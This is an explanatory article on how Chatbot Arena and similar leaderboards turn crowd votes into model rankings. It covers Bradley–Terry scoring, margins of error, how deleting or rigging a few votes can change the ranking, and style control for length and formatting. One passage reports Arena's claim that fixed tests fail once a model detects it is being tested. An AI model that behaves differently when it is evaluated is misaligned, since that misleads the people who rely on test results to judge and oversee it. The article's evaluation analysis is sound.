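# What crowd leaderboards and user ratings tell buyers about AI models

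## The two crowd signals and why buyers look at them

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by the votes of its visitors, who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Its best-known ranking is for chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer written requests in ordinary language. People choosing a chat model, whether for a personal subscription or a company's customer service, often look at the leaderboard early on. They also look at how satisfied existing users seem to be. Users show satisfaction directly by pressing a thumbs-up button under an answer, and indirectly by continuing to use the model.

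Both signals come from large crowds of ordinary users. Each user judges the answer to their own question, and no examiner checks that answer against a key.

### A battle and a thumbs-up

A battle is one comparison on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a user wants a letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit. The user types the request (the prompt), and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes for the better answer. It then draws new models for the next request, according to *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard.

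Users don't have to give a reason for their vote, and nobody checks the answers for accuracy. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper by the platform's builders, explains that they chose this design because it is hard to hold many strangers to one marking scale, but any of them can say which of two answers they prefer. Users who could not decide could keep chatting with both models, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The team also filtered out conversations that revealed a model's name or maker, so that people could not vote for a brand. Similarly, according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the ranking in side-by-side mode, where users pick two named models to compare.

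Arena feeds the valid votes into a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns wins and losses into a strength number for each AI model, called its Arena score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of a related Google model.

A thumbs-up, by contrast, rates an answer on its own. In a chat product, the user normally sees a single answer, from a model whose brand is on the screen, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons beneath it. A user who likes the landlord letter can press thumbs-up without having seen what another model would have written, and the developer can store that rating with the conversation. Most users leave most answers unrated, so the ratings come disproportionately from those who were pleased or annoyed enough to respond.

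On the other hand, this user has a real deposit to recover. The user may return with another problem if the landlord pays, but may not if the letter turns out to be nonsense. Continued use can show things that a vote cast within a minute cannot, though people also keep using a product out of habit, because of its price, or because it came installed on their phone. Developers hold most of these records and publish little of them, so outside buyers see only indirect signs, such as user numbers and colleagues' enthusiasm. A company that runs its own trial can learn more by giving its staff thumbs-up buttons and reading the results.

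### How developers make a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, a program uses an enormous body of text to adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting what comes next. The model can then continue a text in almost any style, but it does not reliably answer questions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example answers to typical requests so that it behaves like an assistant. The next stage is training on human preferences. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the records of these choices are called preference data. The developer commonly uses this data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would approve of a given answer. The chat model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more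 likely. Many developers also train the model on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code.

Votes and thumbs-ups both record human approval, so a developer can use either in the preference stage, and later to choose which finished version to release. Arena's *How It Works* says that the company shares some visitor feedback from Chatbot Arena with model developers. A buyer who consults the leaderboard may therefore be judging a model developed with earlier feedback from the same test.

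### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley. The company, called LMArena for a time, later said it started as "a scrappy academic project" run by a handful of doctoral students and undergraduates. The site opened in late April 2023 under the name of LMSYS, the students' research group, and published its first ranking in May. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) records that the ranking covered nine models, used about 4,700 votes, and put the group's own Vicuna first. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version ranks 393rd of 427, and six of the original nine models hold the last six places.

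By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Developers were paying attention by then, and the project became too big for its university. Its leaders founded Arena Intelligence Inc. in April 2025. The site was then drawing a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. A month later, LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

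Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. Customers pay for detailed analyses of how a model fares with Arena's users. Annualized revenue, which is recent income scaled up to a full year, passed $100 million by June 2026. Arena's chief executive notes that customers pay for the testing they use, so the income does not recur automatically as a subscription would (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a funding round in October that valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

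Figures for the size of Arena's crowd depend on what is counted. In its June announcement, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The same month, Constantin put the number of blind comparisons at a little over 10 million. The November text leaderboard is based on 9,241,799 votes. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the 82 million includes votes on images, video and web design, as well as votes that don't count towards any ranking. Either way, that total is a poor guide to how much evidence supports the chat ranking. The most recent figure for visitors is "tens of millions" a month, which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 attributes to the company in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

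### Who pays, and what follows for independence

Arena sells its evaluations to AI developers, other enterprises and people who build software on top of the models, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Credit-rating agencies are in a similar position when a bond's issuer pays for the rating. Some of Arena's investors also have stakes in AI developers. Khosla Ventures, which co-led the October round, was an early backer of OpenAI.

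The company has responded to this worry with promises. When it launched the paid service, it promised in LMArena's *New Product* to evaluate every model by the same method, whether or not the model's maker is a customer, and to keep the public leaderboard free. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds that the ranking software is open source and that the company releases a fraction of its data so that outsiders can audit the results. The company also has a commercial reason to keep these promises, because labs pay for the crowd's verdict partly because the public believes it, and a single proven case of a purchased rank would badly damage that belief.

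These safeguards address whether a developer can pay for a better score, but they do much less to prevent it from learning more about the voters. Under the same policy, a developer may test several unreleased versions of a model on the site under aliases. Arena gives it the results privately, along with conversation data to help improve the model. Critics say this favors the largest labs. Arena replies that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that large labs submit more because they make more. Both can be true, because a rule that applies equally to all developers still gives the most help to those with the most versions to test.

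In the 2025 funding announcement, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, one of Arena's investors, called the platform's data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". For buyers, the labs' use of this data is a more practical concern than outright favoritism, because it can affect what the scores mean even if Arena keeps all its promises.

### Why buyers want a crowd's opinion at all

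The only way to find out how a chat model will answer a tenant's question is to try it. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers, and even the people who trained it cannot predict its answers by reading them. But hardly anyone has time to try hundreds of models.

The traditional substitute is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, so they remain common. Chiang and colleagues list their weaknesses. One is contamination: questions published online can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. Another is saturation, when the best models all score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Also, much of what people ask a chat model to do has no answer key. For example, one letter to a landlord can be much better than another even when both are correct.

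According to IT之家, Arena added in its October funding announcement that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena has an interest in saying this because it sells the alternative, but the older complaints about leaking and saturation do not depend on its claim. Battles avoid a good part of these two problems. Users bring their own prompts, so there is no fixed list to leak, and a ranking by wins has no maximum score for the best models to cluster near. A new model only has to beat the others, provided that voters can still tell which answer is better.

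The winning model has won on a narrower measure, user satisfaction. In slides for a 2024 machine-learning conference, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues gave their goal as better evaluations and named "the ultimate end-to-end metric: human satisfaction". "End-to-end" means judging the finished answer instead of testing separate skills. The slides illustrate this with a user who notices that one answer has misread the question, finds the other correct and well organized, and votes for it. Satisfaction and quality agree in that example because the user caught the mistake, but a user who missed it might have been just as satisfied with the wrong answer.

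Crowd signals have two limits that are easy to confuse. Resolution is how small a difference between two options a signal can detect, and coverage is which situations and behaviors it samples at all. For example, if one restaurant averages 4.5 stars and its neighbor 4.6, each from thirty diners, there are too few reviews to show that the neighbor is better. Several thousand more might fix that lack of resolution. But if one of the kitchens keeps its chicken too warm, the reviews lack coverage, because diners never see the refrigerator. Another ten thousand reviews of the same kind may reveal nothing about it until people fall ill, and perhaps not even then, so an inspector needs to check the temperature.

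Millions of votes improve a leaderboard's resolution, which helps a buyer judge whether Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead means anything. They may do nothing for its coverage, so the buyer may still not know whether the model will invent a court case in a letter that nobody checks. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, the early battles averaged 1.3 turns, and 77% of conversations were in English. A fault that emerges in the thirtieth exchange, or in Finnish, was therefore unlikely to lose a model any votes.

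A restaurant that gives a free dessert to everyone who posts a five-star review will raise its average rating without improving its cooking. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people aim at it. AI developers have a strong incentive to aim at the Arena score, and in April 2025 Meta was accused of doing so with a version of its Llama 4 model.

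## How votes become a ranking, and how small a difference it can show

Arena estimates the strength of all the models together, so that beating a strong opponent counts for more. Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some meet stronger opponents than others. A model that wins 60% of its battles against last year's models may be worse than one that wins 50% against this year's.

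### From votes to a score

In the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Equal strengths give a chance of one half, and the chance approaches 1 as A pulls ahead.

Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so Arena estimates them by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, write out the procedure. Each battle becomes a row in a table that has one column per model. The row holds +1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and zero for all the others, along with a note of which side won. (Li and colleagues wanted to add further columns, for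 the length and formatting of the answers.)

A computer then estimates the strengths by finding the set that best fits the votes, which is the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for each vote is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the strengths imply for the actual result. A win predicted at 90% adds 0.11 to the total, and an upset predicted at 10% adds 2.3.

These raw strengths are small decimals. To get the Arena score, Arena multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. The formula then becomes:

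P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is A's score minus B's. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 64 to 36, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.575, and multiplying by 173.7 gives a gap of 100 points. If B beats C by the same margin, A's score is 200 points above C's. The formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two.

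The constant is arbitrary because votes measure only differences between models. Arena set it by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). So a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself and can't be meaningfully compared with a score from a different leaderboard.

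The 400-point scale and the name "Elo score", which the press still uses, come from chess. Chatbot Arena first used the chess method, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, and later switched to Bradley–Terry (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*). Adjusting after every game suits people, whose skill changes, but a released model usually stays the same, so last month's votes are as informative as today's. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) also gives a mathematical reason to fit all the votes at once. Such a fit settles on the models' true strengths, provided they exist, while ratings adjusted after every vote never do.

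### Ties and "both are bad"

The formula handles only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. In the calculation that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a decisive vote has a weight of 2, and a tie is recorded as one win and one loss, each with a weight of 1. A tie with a much weaker model therefore lowers the stronger model's score, because its predicted result was better than half a win.

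This calculation treats a "both are bad" vote as a tie. If two models write letters that cite the same invented court case and the user rejects both, the vote has the same effect as a tie between two excellent letters.

Arena also publishes a ranking that leaves out ties, the votes that express no preference. In mid-November 2026, the main ranking listed 4,273 votes involving the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and the version without ties listed 3,309. For the top four models, 23% to 26% of votes were ties. Leaving them out spreads the scores further apart and raises Carbon's from 1,526 to 1,550, but the first eight models stay in the same order.

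### How many votes a small gap needs

Most gaps at the top of the leaderboard are between 1 and 10 points. The table shows the win rate the formula gives for several gaps, and roughly how many decisive votes between two models it would take to detect each gap.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Votes for an even chance of detecting it | Votes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |
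| 7 | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |

The calculation is the same one pollsters use. If two models are almost equal, the share of wins in n votes has a 95% margin of error of about 0.98/√n. To tell 51.4% from 50%, the margin has to shrink to 1.44 percentage points, which takes (0.98/0.0144)², or about 4,600 votes. Even then, the measured lead would fall within the margin of error in half of all such samples, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about twice as many votes. A gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many votes.

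Two models on Chatbot Arena rarely meet that often, but the regression also uses their battles against other models. For a single score, the same arithmetic gives a margin of about 680 points divided by the square root of the model's number of votes. Carbon's 4,273 votes give ±10, the margin Arena published. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a listing, which would give a margin of about ±22. Models with very many votes have somewhat wider margins than this rule predicts, partly because Arena gives some battles more weight than others.

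These margins are confidence intervals, which the example code in Arena-Rank, LMArena's ranking package, computes at the 95% level. If Arena repeatedly collected its votes from the same kind of crowd, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would produce. The intervals account for chance in who voted and what they asked, but not for differences between the crowd and the buyer's own staff.

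### The ranking in the autumn of 2026

In early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with a score of 1,507 (±5), followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505 (±4), according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of battles, so the two models were practically tied. All of the top ten scored at least 1,492, and the tenth model should win almost 48% of its battles against the first.

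Google's Gemini 4 models have since moved to the top of the ranking. The table lists the first eight places for 9–15 November, with scores and margins from Arena and model names from IT之家.

| Place | Model | Arena score | Votes | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
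| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ±4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ±3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 ±5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ±4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |

The last column shows what Arena calls the rank spread, the range from a model's best possible place to its worst. According to Arena's note on its ranking method, the best possible place is one more than the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. The worst is calculated from the number whose entire interval lies below it. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Taken literally, this rule ties Carbon with Claude Opus 5.5, since either could be third, even though their intervals don't touch.

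Arena's rule is cautious. It treats Argon and Muse Wonder as tied, although a test of that pair alone would put Argon ahead. Their scores differ by 11 points, and the margin on that difference is about ±8. For two independent scores, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is smaller than the two margins added together. Some caution is sensible, because anyone who tests hundreds of pairs this way will find some differences that are due only to luck.

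By the pairwise test, Carbon and Argon are tied for first place, and both are probably ahead of Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder and Claude Opus 5.5 are also tied. The five Claude models in places four to eight are tied too, because the largest gap between them is 6 points, with a margin of about ±7.

In the ranking Arena published on 22 November, Carbon was seven points ahead of Argon, which was still within the margin of error. The overview page doesn't show margins of error. Carbon would have needed about 19,000 votes, more than four times as many as it had a week earlier, for its lead to exceed the margin. A newcomer, Gemini 4 Neon, was tied with Muse Wonder at 1,512. Places five to ten ranged from 1,507 down to 1,501, and IT之家 pointed out that only two points separated the seventh model from the tenth.

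Even if the lead were real, few users would notice it. If a quarter of battles between Carbon and Argon ended in ties, Carbon would win 38 or 39 of every 100 and Argon 36 or 37. Carbon's expected win rate is only 54% even against the tenth-ranked model, which is 26 points below it.

Ranks change much faster than scores. Claude Fable 5 fell from first to sixth between early September and late November but lost only three points. According to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on 27 September with 1,509, Argon took it four days later with 1,525, and Carbon took it on 29 October with 1,528. All three scores have since fallen by one to five points. Some decline is expected, because a new model that takes first place on a few thousand votes is more likely to have had good luck than bad.

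### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues tested whether deleting a tiny share of the votes could change the top places. There are too many possible sets of votes to try them all, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes, and reruns the full regression on the rest. Any change of order it finds is therefore certain, but it may miss a change that a different set of deletions would cause.

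Deleting just two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, or 0.003%, moved first place from one preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a very weak model, once to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote affects a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

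Changing the leader on other vote-based leaderboards took more deletions, but not many. Deleting 28 of 29,845 votes was enough in a ranking for questions about images, and 61 of 24,469 in one for web search. In a ranking of professional basketball teams, deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough to swap the top two.

MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much less fragile. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions are the likely reason. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the researchers also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close, so some of its stability may come from a wider gap at the top.

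The experiment deleted the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, rather than a random sample, and the two models were closely related and from the same company. It therefore gives no reason to doubt that a model 100 points ahead is better liked, but it does show that the order of first and second place can depend on a small share of votes. Confidence intervals don't fully protect against this. In some of the datasets, a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for the intervals lost that position when a small share of votes was removed.

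A large total number of votes doesn't make an individual model's score much more precise. The November leaderboard uses more than nine million votes, but Carbon's mid-November score depended mainly on its own 4,273. Deleting roughly fifty of its wins would have erased its four-point lead over Argon, by a rough calculation.

Adding votes can also change the top places. Min and colleagues showed that a few hundred rigged votes, among about 1.7 million, could do so. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The filter should catch people who vote at random, but an attacker who votes normally most of the time would be harder to spot.

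### What the formula takes for granted

The scores are reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold, and one assumption is that the sample of battles is fair. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, and corrects for this by reweighting the votes. If one pairing appears five times as often as another, each of its votes counts one-fifth as much. Arena states in its policy that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling rates it sets. Reweighting does correct for the sampling rates, but it cannot add the votes of people who never visit the site, or undo the advantage of a developer who tests many private variants and publishes the best.

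The mix of votes also changes over time. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chat sessions on its site, turning a tenth of those sessions into battles partway through. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, so it added two terms to the regression to account for these biases. The new battles also include more coding and harder prompts, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't.

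The votes also have to link all the models, directly or through other models. If one group of models had only faced each other, Arena could add 200 points to every score in the group and the scores would fit the votes equally well. Arena retires old models from battles, so a model from 2023 has probably never faced Gemini 4 Carbon. The regression compares the two through a chain of intermediate opponents, and each link adds some error.

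Such chains make sense only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If each pair has the same number of battles, the regression gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing.

The assumption that each model has one strength for all purposes matters most to a buyer. Say half of all prompts ask for code and half for letters. If one model wins 70% of the coding battles and its rival wins 70% of the letter battles, their overall scores come out equal. The rival is 147 points ahead on letters, but a buyer for an office that writes only letters would see the equal scores and reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter which model to choose.

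Chiang and colleagues note that their statistical method gives valid intervals even when the formula doesn't hold exactly. The intervals then describe the best-fitting single number for each model. A narrow interval therefore shows that Arena has measured an average precisely, but a buyer can still be far from that average.

Real models have uneven strengths. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1,797 points and led Arena's ranking for building web pages, 109 points ahead of the third-placed model. That gap corresponds to a 65% win rate against that model, and 1,199 votes were enough to establish it. In mid-November, OpenAI's highest-ranked model was 23rd on the text leaderboard.

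Arena deals with this partly by ranking the models separately for different kinds of prompt. The software category has about three million votes, and Arena's ranking of 22 November puts Carbon one point ahead there. But splitting the votes widens the margins of error. In one narrower category, Arena gives the leader 1,544 (±19) on 1,022 votes, and its true place could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. In a smaller category in December 2025, Arena ranked a model from the Chinese company Baidu first on 179 votes, though its true place could be anywhere from first to 38th.

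## Length and formatting, and what style control removes

An Arena score measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, whatever their reasons. Voters tend to favor longer answers and answers with headings, bold text and lists, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it write more and use more formatting. In August 2024 the leaderboard's operators introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect from the scores.

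### Why long answers win votes

Suppose one model answers the tenant from the earlier example with a plain letter of 120 words. Another writes 200 words, adds a list of documents to enclose, and puts the deadline for a court claim in bold. Most users would probably vote for the second answer, and they may be right, because the list could save the tenant from having to write again. But if the deadline is wrong, the bold type makes it look authoritative, and a user who doesn't know the law can't spot the mistake.

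Large differences in length go with large differences in votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which an answer won only 20% of its comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 2,000 tokens are roughly 1,500 English words.)

AI models that judge other models' answers also tend to prefer longer ones, even when the difference is small. In an experiment in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles. In the pairs where they picked a winner, they chose the longer summary about 74% of the time, although the two summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that human evaluators also rate longer summaries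 higher, so the preference is not limited to visitors to one website.

The preference for longer answers is partly reasonable. People usually rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one, and some users ask for detail. For these reasons, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

But a longer answer contains more statements that could be false. Researchers disagree about whether the rate of errors also rises. In earlier work reviewed in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), two teams found more factual errors in the later parts of long texts, while a third found that longer descriptions did not lead to more invented content. A voter who takes length as a sign of quality will be right on only some questions.

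### How the correction works

Li and colleagues added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z is a difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists. Each c is a style coefficient, which measures how strongly that difference is associated with votes. A program can easily count the formatting because models write it in Markdown, which marks a bold word, for example, with a pair of asterisks on each side.

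Arena estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, from the same votes. If longer answers win more often than their models' strengths would predict, the length coefficient is positive. Arena then ranks the models by strength alone. Dubois and colleagues had already corrected for length in a similar way on AlpacaEval, an automated test in which an AI model judges the answers.

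Li and colleagues did not use the plain difference in tokens for length. They divided it by the total length of both answers:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens look about equally long to a reader, and the formula gives −20/1,020, or −0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but one is twice as long as the other, and the formula gives −20/60, or −0.33. The team treated the counts of headings, bold text and lists the same way, then rescaled all four differences so their coefficients could be compared.

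This example shows how a wordy model can lose its lead. Suppose a verbose model, V, is compared with a concise model, C, in 1,000 battles without ties. V's answer is twice as long as C's in 800 battles and the same length in the other 200. Formatting is the same throughout.

| Battles between V and C | Number | Won by V | V's win rate | V's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V's answer twice as long | 800 | 432 | 54.0% | 28 |
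| Answers equally long | 200 | 96 | 48.0% | −14 |
| All battles | 1,000 | 528 | 52.8% | 19 |

The ordinary regression uses only the overall win rate and puts V 19 points ahead of C. The regression with a length term estimates that being twice as long adds 42 points, the difference between a 28-point lead and a 14-point deficit. With length accounted for, V is 14 points behind C. Two hundred battles would be far too few to establish a 48% win rate, but the real regression estimates one length effect from all pairs of models at once.

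The corrected gap predicts results for battles in which both answers have the same length and formatting. An office that uses V without changing its default style will get V's usual long answers, so the uncorrected lead better predicts how its staff would vote. The corrected score is more useful to a buyer who would limit the length anyway, for instance by telling the model to stay under 100 words. Even then it is only a rough guide, since V may write differently under that instruction than in the battles where it happened to be brief.

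### The first results

The work on style control responded to complaints that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high in the summer of 2024, and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested.

Length was the dominant style factor. The original version of LMSYS's announcement, *Does style matter?*, gives coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Each coefficient is for a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much answers typically differ. On the Arena scale, a difference of that size in length was worth about 43 points, enough for the model with longer answers to get 56% of the votes against an equally strong model. The same difference in the use of lists was worth about 5 points.

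When the team corrected for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so this coefficient included some of the effect of length.

The table shows how five models' ranks changed under each version of the correction.

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
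| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and the Claude models rose. LMSYS also named Meta's Llama-3.1-405B as a model that rose substantially, but its overall rank was still sixth with the full correction. On hard prompts, it climbed from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o stayed first overall under every version of the correction.

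Claude 3 Opus gained more from the correction for formatting than from the one for length, even though length had the larger coefficient. A coefficient describes the effect on a typical vote, but a model's change in rank also depends on how much its responses differ from its rivals' in length or formatting. Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less formatting than most of its rivals.

### Style control since 2024

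Style control has since become the usual way to rank chat models on the site. LLM Reference, a website that tracks model scores, labels the style-controlled text ranking as the default view. It lists Gemini 4 Carbon there with 1,527.5 points on 28 October 2026, which matches the score that put Carbon in first place that week. The autumn scores in the previous section therefore almost certainly include style control.

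A buyer can still look up the uncorrected ranking. In 2026 Arena released the history of its leaderboards, including rankings both with and without style control for text, user-uploaded images, web search and documents.

The correction suits some uses better than others. In August 2025 Arena went back to using the uncorrected formula by default for its web search ranking, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. On the text leaderboard, the style coefficients stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

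In April 2025 Arena also tested sentiment control, a version that corrects for emojis and tone. Arena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. The losses to very negative answers are probably because some users ask a model to make fun of them and are disappointed when it stays polite.

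When the correction also covered tone and emojis, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said it would add sentiment control to all categories. The ranking history Arena released a year later has no separate version for sentiment control.

### How far style moves models now

Style control did not change the top two places on Chatbot Arena in June 2025. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) reproduces the ranking with and without style control, and Google's two leading models were first and second in both. Lower down, style control moved a DeepSeek model from third to sixth and an xAI model from third to seventh. The four models that shared third place without style control were within six points of each other, so a small change in score was enough to separate them.

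More recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a French government site that also collects blind votes between two models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting, leaving out anything the models wrote later.

Correcting for formatting alone barely changed the scores overall, with a correlation of 0.985 between the scores before and after (1 would be perfect agreement). But many models had nearly equal scores, so small changes moved some of them many places in the ranking. Mistral Large fell from third to 24th and Mistral Medium from second to 15th, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the correction also covered response length and features of the language, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, 36 of the 116 models moved by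 at least ten places.

Bold text mattered more than length on Compar:IA, the opposite of what Li and colleagues had found. With all the features in the regression, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they covered different crowds and models, and Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences while Li and colleagues divided by the total. Still, buyers can't assume that the effects measured on one site in 2024 apply everywhere.

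In an independent analysis of LMArena's 2025 votes, Liu (2026) tested how well style alone predicts the winner. Liu gave a program 11 features of each pair of answers, such as word count, bold text and number of paragraphs, but not the answers' content. The program ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Better models may write longer answers, so Liu repeated the test on pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Style still predicted the winner, but with a score of only 58.5%, compared with 53% from knowing which two models were competing. Among these closely matched models, word count lost most of its influence, while paragraphs and bullet points mattered more.

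Liu overstates the case in concluding that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". A score of 58.5% is much closer to guessing than to certainty, so the 11 features leave out most of what decides a close battle. Two models that are equally good on average can also differ on a single prompt, and the better answer may well be the one with more paragraphs.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

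Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, runs SEAL Showdown in its own chat application. During a user's chat with one model, the application occasionally shows a second answer from another model, with the names hidden, and prompts the user to pick the better one. Scale AI corrects for three style features: length, the amount of Markdown and the time each answer took to load. It uses plain differences rather than proportional ones, so the gap between answers of 500 and 520 tokens counts the same as the gap between answers of 20 and 40.

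In September 2025, correcting for style moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote long answers, from first to fourth among the 13 models on the leaderboard, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat took first place. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to eighth, and would have fallen to tenth if the correction had covered only length.

OpenAI's o3 often returned answers without Markdown, and Scale AI used the text as it came from each developer's programming interface. Correcting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth, but applying all three corrections put it back in ninth. A company that adds its own formatting to answers would not see the disadvantage o3 had with these voters.

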